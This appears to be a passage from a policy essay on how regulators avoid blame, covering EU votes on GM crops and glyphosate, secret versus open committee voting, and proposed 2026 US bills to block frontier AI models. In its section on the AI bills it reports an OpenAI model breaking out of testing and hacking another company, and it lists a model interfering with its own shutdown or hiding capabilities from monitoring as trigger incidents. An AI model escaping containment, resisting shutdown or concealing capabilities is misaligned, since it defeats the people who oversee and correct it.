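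Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2017), in *Government responsiveness in the European Union*, found that governments also follow opinion at home when they vote on other EU legislation, and attributed this to the pressure of national elections. A government that votes against a crop because its voters dislike it is representing them and also avoiding their blame, so this evidence fits both explanations.

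Abstentions are a better test of blame avoidance, because a government with a clear view could vote that way. But a government may also abstain because its coalition parties disagree or because it wants a compromise that isn't on offer. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees During 2013* notes that drafts on genetically modified food and feed leave little room for amendment, so a second vote is unlikely to change the result. Smart and colleagues counted abstentions together with votes against, so their results can't be used for this test.

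Fear of blame helps explain why governments have put up with two decades of deadlock. Europe's livestock farmers depend on imported protein, especially soybeans, and many of the soybeans on the world market are genetically modified. If governments blocked these imports, feed would cost more and farmers would complain. Governments know that the Commission will probably authorise the crop, so they can abstain or vote no and still get the feed. This is the free riding that models of committees predict, except that governments leave the risk to the Commission instead of to each other.

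Disagreement probably explains why most of these votes end without a majority. Blame avoidance probably explains some of the abstentions, but nobody has measured how many. The best experiment would be to count a deadlock as a refusal and see whether governments that need the feed start voting yes.

### The weedkiller glyphosate

Governments use the same committees and majority to decide whether to renew approval of glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In the summer of 2016 they deadlocked, and the Commission extended the approval for a limited period. EUbusiness described this as a failure by member states to take responsibility.

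In November 2017 EU governments did reach a decision on renewing the approval of glyphosate. The Commission had cut the proposed renewal to five years, and 18 of the then 28 states, with just over 65% of the population, voted for it. Nine voted against and one abstained. Germany's vote was decisive. It had abstained earlier that month because its governing parties disagreed, but its agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, then had it vote yes over the environment minister's objection. Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him. Abstaining again would have spared him the rebuke, but he had broken an agreed procedure within his own government, which was a fair reason to criticise him whatever one thought of glyphosate.

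France voted against, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to ban glyphosate there within three years. The government had abandoned the plan by 2023, according to *I very much regret this*, a report on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified food.

When glyphosate's approval came up again in October 2023, a majority of states supported a ten-year renewal, but they had only 55% of the EU's population, according to the trade-union site Rel UITA. At the appeal committee in November, Italy switched from yes to abstention. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Italy, Malta and the Netherlands abstained, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) and GMWatch. That leaves 17 states in favour.

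The seventeen states in favor were enough to pass the first test, but they had only about 42% of the EU's population. The seven that abstained had about 55%, and the three opponents about 3%. If only the votes cast had counted, the supporters would have had about 93% of the population of the voting states, and the renewal would have passed easily. The abstaining governments therefore blocked a renewal that only three governments voted against.

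Their reasons seem to have differed. France wanted a seven-year renewal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*, so its abstention may have been a sincere request for a shorter one. A Commission spokesman said a change was legally possible but would still have needed a qualified majority. Germany's governing parties disagreed with each other again. Its agriculture minister said he very much regretted the renewal, although his government had not voted against it.

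The European Commission's *Commission Daily News* (2023) said that the Commission was "now obliged to adopt a decision" on glyphosate and cited safety assessments by EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency. If glyphosate turns out to be more harmful than these agencies believe, the governments can blame the Commission, which can blame the agencies.

### The Commission's attempts to share the blame

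In September 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, complained to the European Parliament that governments that couldn't agree on glyphosate were forcing the Commission to decide. He called this undemocratic and promised to change the rules.

The Commission had already tried letting governments act on their own. Since 2015, a member state has been able to ban growing a genetically modified crop on its territory even if the EU has authorised it. More than half of the states soon used this right, including the Netherlands, which had voted for every crop at the EU level. These governments were evidently willing to take responsibility for a refusal that their voters liked. Smart and colleagues doubted that the reform would end the deadlock, and it didn't. Most applications are for importing food and feed, which the new right doesn't cover. A similar proposal for food and feed,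 also from 2015, never became law.

The 2017 proposal dealt with the voting itself. The European Commission wanted to make four changes to the appeal committee:

- Only votes for or against would count towards the majority, as long as more than half of the states voted.
- After a no opinion, the chair could call another meeting and ask for ministers to attend.
- The public would learn how each state had voted.
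- If there was still no opinion, the Commission could ask the Council for non-binding advice.

The Commission said it wanted governments to "assume their responsibilities". Legal scholars disagreed about the plan. Verfassungsblog's *No More Blame Game* (2017) argued that the Commission was right to refuse sole blame for decisions that governments had helped to make. A reply on the same site, *The Proposed Amendment of the Comitology Regulation* (2017), called the proposal largely flawed on constitutional grounds.

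The first change would have had the biggest effect, because it would have removed the main advantage of abstaining. A government that abstained would have been letting the others decide, and its critics could have said so. But some abstainers might have voted no instead, and a large group could have stayed away to prevent a quorum, so the Commission could have ended up with more rejections or the same deadlocks.

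The European Parliament went further, voting 429 to 85, with 182 abstentions, for amendments that would have let the Commission authorise a product in sensitive areas such as health only if governments gave a positive opinion (European Parliament's *Mechanisms for control by Member States*). A deadlock would then have kept the product off the market. Each government would also have had to give detailed reasons for its vote or abstention. One amendment proposed in committee stated that neither the Commission nor the member states wished to take responsibility for certain decisions, and called for unanimity (Parltrack, 2017).

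None of this became law. The reform needed the agreement of the Council, where the same governments sit, and they had little to gain from giving up an arrangement that suited them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) reported. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published that October, made the withdrawal official and also withdrew the 2015 proposal on food and feed.

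The Commission still gets the complaints, including from the European Parliament. On October 21, 2026, the Parliament voted 442 to 196 to object to renewing the authorisation of a genetically modified soybean, its 31st such objection since the 2024 election, according to Votemap's *Objection to the renewal of the authorisation for GM soya MON 87769*. All 31 passed, but they don't bind the Commission, so it has kept authorising crops. Members of the Parliament can therefore oppose a crop without dealing with the consequences of a ban, much as governments can. In its objection to the NK603 × T25 maize, the Parliament criticised a "persistent democratic deficit".

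Another way to reduce the blame is to hold fewer votes. In June 2026 the Parliament approved new rules on genetically modified plants (Mishra, 2026, *European Parliament backs new GMO rules*). Meunier (2026), writing for an outlet critical of such crops, says in *The European Commission as absolute ruler over GMO and pesticide legislation?* that the Commission's proposals would remove most of the regulation of these plants. He says the Commission also wants to authorise products without a time limit. Governments would then no longer have to vote on renewals every ten years, but they would lose a regular chance to correct a mistake.

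### Whom people blame for shared decisions

Governments gain from leaving a decision to the Commission only if people then blame the Commission. Research on other EU policies suggests that people often do, but not always.

In *Multilevel Blame Games*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl (2020) assume that politicians prefer to blame another level of government, so national ministers blame the EU and EU officials blame national governments. They add that politicians can do this only where the other level helped make or carry out the policy. In disputes over border control, asylum and migrants' welfare entitlements, the two ideas together better explained whom politicians blamed than either did alone.

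Politicians' statements aren't necessarily what the public hears most. In *European Blame Games* (2024), Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues studied about 1,700 statements of blame from newspaper coverage of ten EU policy failures. Most of the blame fell on EU institutions such as the Commission in some cases, on particular national governments in others, and on "the EU" or "Brussels" in general in the rest. Blame for the deaths of refugees in the Mediterranean followed the last of these patterns. Governments blamed the EU's border agency, the agency and the Commission blamed governments, and nobody stood out as responsible. Rittberger and other colleagues had described this diffusion of blame in 2017.

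Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues also conclude that blame tends to move towards those who were responsible, because other politicians and the press challenge implausible accusations. This should limit how far governments can shift blame. But it may not help the Commission with genetically modified crops, because the Commission did authorise them. To defend itself, it has to explain qualified majorities and abstentions, which are much harder to fit into a headline than the accusation.

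None of the ten cases concerns approval of a product. They also start from policies that people already considered failures, whereas no authorised crop has caused a disaster comparable to thalidomide. It is therefore uncertain whether governments that abstained would escape blame if a crop did serious harm, since reporters would have a list of the states that could have blocked the crop.

### When an AI panel would stall

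A panel that approved frontier models could stall in the same way if abstentions counted towards the total and someone else had to decide after a deadlock. Suppose the panel has nine agencies and five must vote yes to approve a model. If four vote yes, one votes no and four abstain, the panel reaches no decision, although supporters outnumber opponents by four to one. Abstainers who wanted the model released and expected the president to release it anyway could get that outcome without voting for it.

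The risk of a stall would depend partly on whom the members answered to. American agencies all work for the same president, who can order them to agree. An international panel would be much more like the EU's committees, because each government would answer to its own voters. A stall would be most likely if those voters had strong views about AI in general, since governments might then vote the same way on every model, regardless of the test results.

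The default would matter too, as it does when a single official does nothing. Members who want the result of a deadlock can get it by abstaining, without voting for it.

A panel would be much less likely to stall if its members broadly agreed about the product, as they seem to with medicines, or if silence counted as a yes. Counting only yes and no votes would also help, unless most abstainers switched to voting no. The power to offer a compromise would help too. The shorter renewal may have helped glyphosate win a majority in 2017, and an AI panel could similarly approve a model for six months or for a limited group of customers.

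Stalling does not necessarily keep a model off the market. In the EU, stalled crops have mostly been approved after a delay, because the Commission has a favourable safety opinion to rely on and may be taken to court if it does nothing. If the final decision-maker had unclear test results and no duty to decide, a model might wait indefinitely. Even a three-month delay, which matters little for a maize authorised for ten years, could be long enough for a rival to overtake a frontier model.

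## Secret votes and unnamed officials

Abstaining hides little, because reporters usually find out which governments abstained, as they did with glyphosate. A panel that approved frontier models could hide more by voting in secret, and a government could withhold its reviewers' names or even the rules they apply. These arrangements protect different people, although all of them are called anonymous.

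| Arrangement | What stays hidden | Whom people can still blame |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot with a published result | How each member voted | The panel as a whole and whoever appointed it; every member, if the vote was unanimous |
| Collective decision with no named author | Who in the government made the choice | The institution and its head |
| Unnamed reviewers under a named chief | Who assessed the model | The chief; within the agency, also the reviewers |
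| Secret rules | What standard the model had to meet | Whoever announces the decision |

The US government used more than one of these arrangements in 2026. Lutnick signed the letter that restricted Anthropic's models, while the testers at CAISI stayed unnamed. Nobody in the administration admits to clearing GPT-5.6.

Anonymity also depends on who is looking. Superiors know which reviewers worked on a model, and so, very often, does its developer.

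### Why seeing a decision can make it worse

The effect of transparency, which economists usually expect to improve experts' work, depends on what the public sees, as Prat (2005) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*. Letting the public learn how a decision turned out encourages an expert to get it right, but letting the public see the decision itself may encourage the expert to do whatever an able person would probably have done. Prat assumes a single expert who wants to look able, doesn't know how able they are, and has no contract that ties pay to results.

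Suppose that half of all AI models are dangerous and half of all reviewers are able. Able reviewers always recognise a dangerous model, but with a safe one they do no better than a coin toss. Weak reviewers toss a coin every time. (The proportions come from Prat's example, which has nothing to do with AI.)

If reviewers followed their evidence and the public saw both the decision and the outcome, the public would give a reviewer who refused a dangerous model a two-thirds chance of being able, and one who approved it no chance. With a safe model, the public would put the chance at one half whatever the reviewer decided. Refusing never looks worse than approving and sometimes looks much better, so every reviewer refuses every model, and half the decisions are wrong. If the public learned only whether each decision was right, it would put the chance at 60% after a right decision and 40% after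 a wrong one. Reviewers would then follow their evidence and be right 62.5% of the time.

The problem arises because able reviewers differ from less able ones almost entirely in how well they spot dangerous models. If able reviewers also recognised at least 75% of safe models, they would follow their evidence even when the public could see their decisions, and this openness would help the public tell which reviewers were able. If the difference lay mainly in recognising safe models, reviewers might approve everything.

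This is hard to apply to the final decision on a frontier model, since everybody can see whether the model was released. It applies better to earlier steps, such as a reviewer's recommendation or a panel member's vote. Prat also found that showing people an action is safer when they are more likely to learn its consequences, and concluded that governments shouldn't reveal an action before its consequences are known. Sweden, which has perhaps the strongest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until officials have carried it out. Under Prat's rule, votes to refuse an AI model might have to stay secret indefinitely, because the consequences of refusing it may never become known.

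Fox and Van Weelden (2012) showed in *Costly transparency* that even letting the public learn a decision's consequences can do harm when one kind of error is worse than the other. An official who wants to be right as often as possible will approve a model with a 5% risk of harm, because approval is right 95% of the time. But if the harm would be 30 times as large as the benefit, the public should want the official to refuse any model with a risk above about 3%.

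### Committees that guard their reputations

In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) studied committee members who each want to look competent. When their votes are secret, the public judges them all by the group's decision, and they reinforce whatever bias the voting rule already has. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, members vote against it more often. A likely reason is that a no vote is easier to hide. If all nine members of a panel must agree to approve an AI model, an approval reveals that everyone voted yes, but a refusal doesn't reveal who voted no.

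Public votes remove this effect in Levy's model, so an open committee accepts more reforms than a secret one. But a secret committee with the right voting rule may still make better decisions, so Levy doesn't conclude that openness is always better.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) instead assumes that members talk before they vote, care about the result as well as their reputations, and face a public that sees the decision but not how it turns out. It also assumes that able members all see the truth, so disagreement is a sign that at least one member isn't able. Members therefore want to present a united front once the committee has decided.

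This can distort the decision too. Suppose half of all AI models are safe, and a panel of two approves a model only if both members think it is safe. Each member is equally likely to be able to tell or to be guessing. After an approval, the public should put the chance that each member is able at 60%, because the two must have agreed. After a refusal, the chance is only 45%, because they may have disagreed. The members therefore have a reason to approve some models that they should refuse. In general, members' concern for their reputation pushes such a committee towards the less expected decision, because that decision requires more agreement. If a panel normally approved models and refused one only when every member thought it was dangerous, the same concern would push it towards refusal.

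The US central bank's interest-rate committee seems to hide its disagreements. Only 8% of its members' policy votes between 1966 and 1996 were dissents, and a former vice-chairman said governors should argue in meetings but "close ranks in public". The low dissent rate could also mean discussion persuades members.

### When secret votes leak

In the model of overcautious committees, a member who votes for a harmful product incurs a disesteem penalty, *K*. A secret ballot should reduce this penalty. In the earlier example, with *K* at 1, a yes vote carried an expected penalty of 0.05, and the official voted no when the chance of being pivotal was below 0.05 / 9, or about 0.56%.

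Suppose the ballot is secret but each vote has a 10% chance of leaking. The expected penalty after a harmful approval falls from 1 to 0.1, and the overall expected penalty for a yes vote falls to 0.005. The critical chance of being pivotal becomes 0.005 / 9, or about 0.056%. If each colleague votes yes with 90% probability, the official will vote yes on a committee of eleven, where the chance of being pivotal is 0.15%, and no on a committee of thirteen, where it is 0.049%. With open votes, the official switched to no between seven members and nine, so secrecy weakens the incentive to vote no but does not remove it.

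Secrecy makes a bigger difference when members strongly fear the penalty. With *K* at 100 and open votes, a committee of nine approved the model only 29% of the time. If votes are secret but leak one time in ten, the same calculation gives an approval rate of about 97%.

These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that leaks are as likely after a disaster as at any other time. Legislators can demand the records, and members who voted no have a strong incentive to say so. If votes nearly always leak after a disaster, secrecy hardly reduces the penalty, however well the panel keeps its other secrets. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, assume that members can't credibly reveal their own votes afterwards. Otherwise everyone who had voted correctly would do so, and the ballot would in effect be public.

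A secret ballot also doesn't protect members from blame for approving a model if approval must be unanimous, because the approval shows that they all voted for it.

### Drug panels and central bankers

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees announced their votes and reasons one at a time, so the last to speak knew how the others had voted. That August, the committees began voting simultaneously, which hides each vote from colleagues until everyone has voted. Members then state their votes for the record, so the public still learns how each one voted.

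*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares meetings before and after the change, using 563 transcripts from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjustment for differences in products, members and questions, the fall is smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

Discussions ranged more widely after the change, and by the study's estimate this accounts for slightly more than half of the fall. The obvious explanation, that late voters had been copying early ones, would therefore be only part of the cause. Members who could no longer wait for their colleagues' votes apparently had to ask them what they thought. The share of questions that mentioned another member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and quiet members spoke more.

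Recommendations may have improved as well. Companies or the FDA later withdrew 8.6% of the drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved in the earlier period, and 3.4% of those in the later one. With only 11 withdrawals in total, that difference could easily be chance. Among drugs that went on sale without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%, which is less likely to be chance. Among drugs that already had one, the share whose warning the FDA later strengthened fell only from 22.2% to 18.2%. Committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before (72.1%, up from 67.2%), so they hadn't simply become stricter. However, every committee changed its procedure at once, leaving no control group, and the later drugs had been on sale for fewer years when the researchers counted.

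The reform suggests that a panel can publish every name and still get much of the independence people hope for from a secret ballot, though some treat it as a case for secrecy.

Almost nobody at the FDA or among its critics seems to have wanted a secret ballot. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees*, found one brief mention of the idea in the agency's documents, where the agency dismissed it because the public should be able to identify each opinion with a particular expert. They add that a secret ballot would often have been impractical, because 17 of the 38 pre-reform votes they studied were unanimous, and publishing those totals would have revealed how every member voted.

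Committee members seem to value voting despite the exposure. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members, and 87% called voting very important, according to *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. People who dread publicity may have declined to serve, however. The FDA referred 55% of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee but only 6% of those it approved in 2021, so its own staff now make most of these judgements without a public vote.

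The central bank's experience is mainly about publishing what members say, because its interest-rate committee already published their votes when it agreed in 1993 to publish full transcripts of its meetings after five years. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) reviews research on this change. Hansen and colleagues (2015) used machine learning to compare the transcripts and found that discussions became more scripted and that younger members began to talk more like the chairman. Younger members have more of their careers ahead of them, so this looks like the conformism that Prat predicted. But scripted remarks may also be better prepared, and the finding doesn't show that the committee set worse interest rates.

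Meade and Stasavage (2008) also found that discussions changed. Swank, Swank and Visser (2009), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, used the same evidence to support a different theory, so the evidence can't easily settle which theory is right. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee at the time, feared that members would hold their honest discussions elsewhere. Swank and Visser (2007) modeled this worry in *Is transparency to no avail?*, where pressure for openness leads members to meet privately beforehand. An AI panel with televised meetings might likewise hold its frank discussions by phone.

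### Secret and open votes in the laboratory

Fehrler and Hughes tested the effect of secrecy with 132 students in Zurich. Pairs of voters had to work out whether a jar was blue or red. A quarter of voters learned the true colour, while the rest got a hint that was right 55% of the time. The pair's decision was blue unless both voted red. An observer then estimated how likely each voter was to have been well informed, and voters with higher estimates earned more.

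| Error | Only the decision is public | Votes are public too | Votes and discussion are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing red when the jar was blue | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Choosing blue when the jar was red | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| All errors | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |

Chance could explain the differences in total errors, but the two kinds of error clearly moved in opposite directions. If red stands for approving an AI model, publishing the votes cut false approvals by almost half and raised false refusals by more than three quarters. Levy's model predicts the reverse, because in it secrecy favours the status quo.

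Fehrler and Hughes had predicted this pattern for full openness. A voter who changes their mind after hearing a colleague reveals that they were unsure, so badly informed voters stick to their first opinion and pairs seldom agree on red. Fehrler and Hughes had also expected public votes with a private discussion to work as well as secrecy, but this arrangement did not.

Whether the public should prefer open votes then depends on how much harm each error does. If half of AI models were harmful, as in the experiment, open votes would do less damage when a false approval does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false refusal. If only one model in ten were harmful and voters behaved the same way, a false approval would have to do about 14 times as much harm. That is easy to believe of a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but much harder to believe of a slightly better coding assistant.

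Mattozzi and Nakaguma added private interests by putting 216 students in Bologna into committees of three and paying each member a bonus if the committee chose that member's favourite colour. When the bonus was large, committees decided correctly 66.5% of the time with secret votes and 77.8% with public ones. Members who knew the right answer but stood to gain from the wrong one voted correctly 41% of the time in secret and 79% in public. When the bonus was small, secret and public voting did about equally well over the whole experiment, though secrecy did better in the last five rounds. Uninformed members were then more willing to abstain in secret, which left the choice to members who knew the right answer.

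Mattozzi and Nakaguma gave voters 9 points for a correct public vote and 1 point for a correct secret one, so their experiment didn't test whether publicity rewards good judgement. A panel member who correctly refuses a dangerous AI model may get no such reward, because the public may never learn that the refusal was correct.

### The case against secrecy

The Bologna results support the oldest objection to secret votes, that they make favouritism easier. The effect of secrecy depends on the kind of interest a reviewer has, a distinction Urfalino and Costa take from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer needs its goodwill, so a secret ballot frees them to vote honestly. But a reviewer who owns shares in the developer gains from an approval whether or not the vote is secret, so secrecy only makes the favouritism harder to spot. In 2005, after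 an FDA committee narrowly supported two controversial painkillers, a study commissioned by *The New York Times* found that 10 of the committee's 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Because the votes were public, critics could compare them with those ties.

Secrecy may also make reviewers careless. *Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (2012) presents a model in which members work harder to inform themselves when the process is open, and so make correct decisions more often. This result is theoretical, but a busy expert might well skim a 400-page test report if nobody will know how they voted.

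Without a record of votes, an agency also can't learn which reviewers have good judgement. Outsiders can't learn from the votes either. Researchers could study the 2007 reform only because the FDA publishes its committees' transcripts.

Finally, people who can't tell who made a decision blame someone they can identify. If reviewers are unnamed, their chief takes the blame for all of them, and may become more cautious than any of them would have been. A chief with powerful friends might instead become more lenient, and overrule the reviewers without outsiders noticing.

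Defenders of secrecy can answer some of these objections. An agency can keep a private record of each reviewer's judgements and check it against what happens later. It can also publish the reasons for a decision without names, so that critics can attack the argument, although in a field as small as AI testing they may guess who wrote it. Anonymity may also protect against favouritism, because a developer can't easily court a reviewer it can't identify. In *A Capture Theory of Committees*, Yildirim (2016) argues that keeping members anonymous but accountable for their votes can help deter outside influence.

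Delayed publication, as with the central bank's transcripts, is a compromise between secret and open votes. The bank's five-year delay may be too long for AI, because by then several generations of models will have been replaced and the reviewers may have left. But a short delay might expose the votes before slow harms appear. The publication date should be fixed in advance. If an agency released the votes only after a disaster, it would expose only the members who had approved something harmful, so members would fear the disesteem penalty almost as much as in an open vote.

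### Secret rules in Washington

The administration kept the US testing framework private, so the rules themselves are secret. The theories above give little support for this. Prat and Levy ask whether the public should see what particular experts did, while Visser and Swank assume that the public sees only the experts' decision. None of them argues for hiding the standard that the experts apply.

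A better defence of secrecy is that outsiders could misuse the information, a concern Prat sets aside as a separate matter. For example, developers might train a model to pass a published test. But this is a reason to hide the tests and perhaps the exact thresholds, not which agency decides or how a developer can appeal.

The objections to secret votes apply even more strongly to secret rules, since critics can't show that officials bent a rule nobody else has seen. The secrecy also does little to reduce officials' fear of blame, because the heads of the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency are publicly known.

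The framework also hides more from the public than from developers. OpenAI's experts spent days in Washington answering questions about GPT-5.6, so the company presumably knew whom to complain to. In an earlier example, blame for a false approval (*A*) was 100 and blame for a false refusal (*R*) was 50. An official who cared only about blame therefore approved any model with a risk below 33%, although society's threshold was 20%. If secrecy halves *A* because the public can't tell who was at fault, but *R* stays the same because the developer still knows, the official's threshold rises to 50 / (50 + 50), or 50%.

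## How proposed US laws would distribute the blame

A statute can determine whether an official's inaction counts as refusal or approval. An official who never opens the file in effect refuses the model if the law requires permission for a release, but approves it if a release goes ahead unless an official blocks it.

Drug law has used both defaults. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Now the FDA must approve a drug before it can be sold, so a reviewer with the same doubts can wait.

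Among the main AI bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act would require frontier models to get approval. The proposals below would instead let someone block a model, so an AI official in Kelsey's position would have to act to keep a dangerous one from the public.

### Omission bias

People tend to judge causing harm more harshly than allowing the same harm by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children. Anyone who wanted the fewest deaths should have accepted a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below that, and the reluctant ones set it at about 5 on average. They were also reluctant when they imagined setting policy for many children. Some explained that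 they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths from the flu.

*Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) kept the person's motive the same as well. In one of its stories, a tennis player knows his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing and hopes he will eat it. In one ending, the player recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it unprompted and the player keeps quiet. Many participants thought recommending the dressing was worse than keeping quiet.

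People seem to take advantage of this. In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) let participants take money from another person either by acting or by letting a timer run out. Participants let the timer run out more often when a third person could punish them.

The default could therefore change whether an official approves too readily or refuses too readily. Suppose again that society loses 100 from a false approval and 25 from a false refusal, so its threshold is 20%. Suppose blame is in the same proportion (*A* is 100 and *R* is 25), so an official who cares only about blame has the same threshold as society. Now suppose people assign half as much blame to an error that comes from doing nothing.

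- Under an approval gate, doing nothing refuses the model. *R* falls to 12.5, and the official's threshold falls to 12.5 / 112.5, or 11%.
- Under a power to block, doing nothing leaves the model on the market. *A* falls to 50, and the threshold rises to 25 / 75, or 33%.

The official would wrongly refuse a model with a 15% risk under the gate, and wrongly leave one with a 25% risk on the market under the power to block. (The halving is invented, like the other numbers.)

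The real difference in blame between acting and failing to act may be smaller. Connolly and Reb (2003) criticised the method of the vaccine experiments and found little sign of the bias in their own experiments. A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, found a moderate average effect that varied a lot between studies. Haidt and Baron (1996) found that people distinguished less between harmful acts and failures to act when the person who failed to act had a special responsibility to the victim. An official whose job is to stop dangerous models has that kind of responsibility.

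The discount also seems to depend on whether anyone can prove that the inaction was a choice. In another set of experiments, DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011) found that people judged a fatal omission more harshly if the person had pressed a button that did nothing, because pressing it showed that the person had decided not to help. Amazon's call about Fable may have had a similar effect on officials in June, because after the warning they could no longer blame inaction on ignorance.

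### Four proposals for a power to block

None of the four proposals had become law by December 6, 2026. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day. An OpenAI model had recently broken out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

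In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting their own bill, but the talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Disagreements with Anthropic had put a nearly finished deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. Anthropic's own draft bill became public in October, when Politico described it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a separate bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

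| Proposal | Who can stop a model | What must be shown, and to whom | Time limits | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk, in the secretary's own written finding; a preliminary judgement is enough at first | A first order lapses within 45 days, a final one after 90 unless renewed | The secretary after a hearing; federal courts, for final orders |
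| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | That a serious incident has already happened, to the secretary's satisfaction | The company has 48 hours to object, and the secretary five days to answer | A federal appeals court |
| Senate draft | The government, probably the Commerce Department | That the model is unsafe; negotiators had not settled the details | None reported | A federal court |
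| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe, to the judge | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Higher courts, presumably |

### The FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the act, such as help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The definition covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Officials could raise that figure but not lower it, so the emergency power would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

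If the secretary wrongly blocked a model, critics would know to blame the secretary. A new under secretary for AI security would give advice, but the secretary could ignore it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's text applies this limit even to the president. Officials might still be able to use export controls for a different reason, such as Chinese access to the model.

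Blame for a harmful model that nobody blocked would be harder to assign. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. If the secretary then did nothing and people died, the referral would be strong evidence against the secretary. If the evaluator had missed the danger, critics would probably blame the evaluator and the developer, and the secretary could truthfully claim to have received no warning. A smaller developer would have no licensed evaluator to share the blame with.

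The bill also makes blame easier to avoid by setting different standards for evaluators and the secretary. Evaluators must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the calculation that gives society's threshold. The secretary can intervene only if a catastrophic risk is imminent. A model could therefore fail the evaluator's test for months before the secretary could stop it, and both could later say that they had followed the law.

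### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

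The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower because it covers only models that have caused an incident, not those that merely could cause such harm. Its definition of an incident also excludes those that occur during structured testing, so it might exclude the OpenAI breakout, which began as an internal test. Lawyers could argue, however, that the test ended when the model got out.

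Under this bill, people would mainly blame the developer for the first disaster, since the secretary could not have used the new power to prevent it. After that, the secretary would be much more exposed to blame, because a second disaster with the same model would follow an incident the government already knew about. The secretary would also be responsible for an unnecessary shutdown, but could defend it fairly easily because something had visibly gone wrong. That would be harder if hospitals or power companies depended on the model. The bill directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing rules for how companies must be able to shut models down.

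The default changes once the secretary has issued an order. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. Doing nothing would then keep the model switched off. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order eventually lapses if officials do nothing, and the model can return. A passive official would therefore be lenient under both bills before a ban, but after one would be lenient only under the FRONTIER Act.

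### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

The Senate negotiators had published no text when Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarised a Reuters report on their plans. Developers would have a duty of care to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps. A company whose model the government blocked could go to court.

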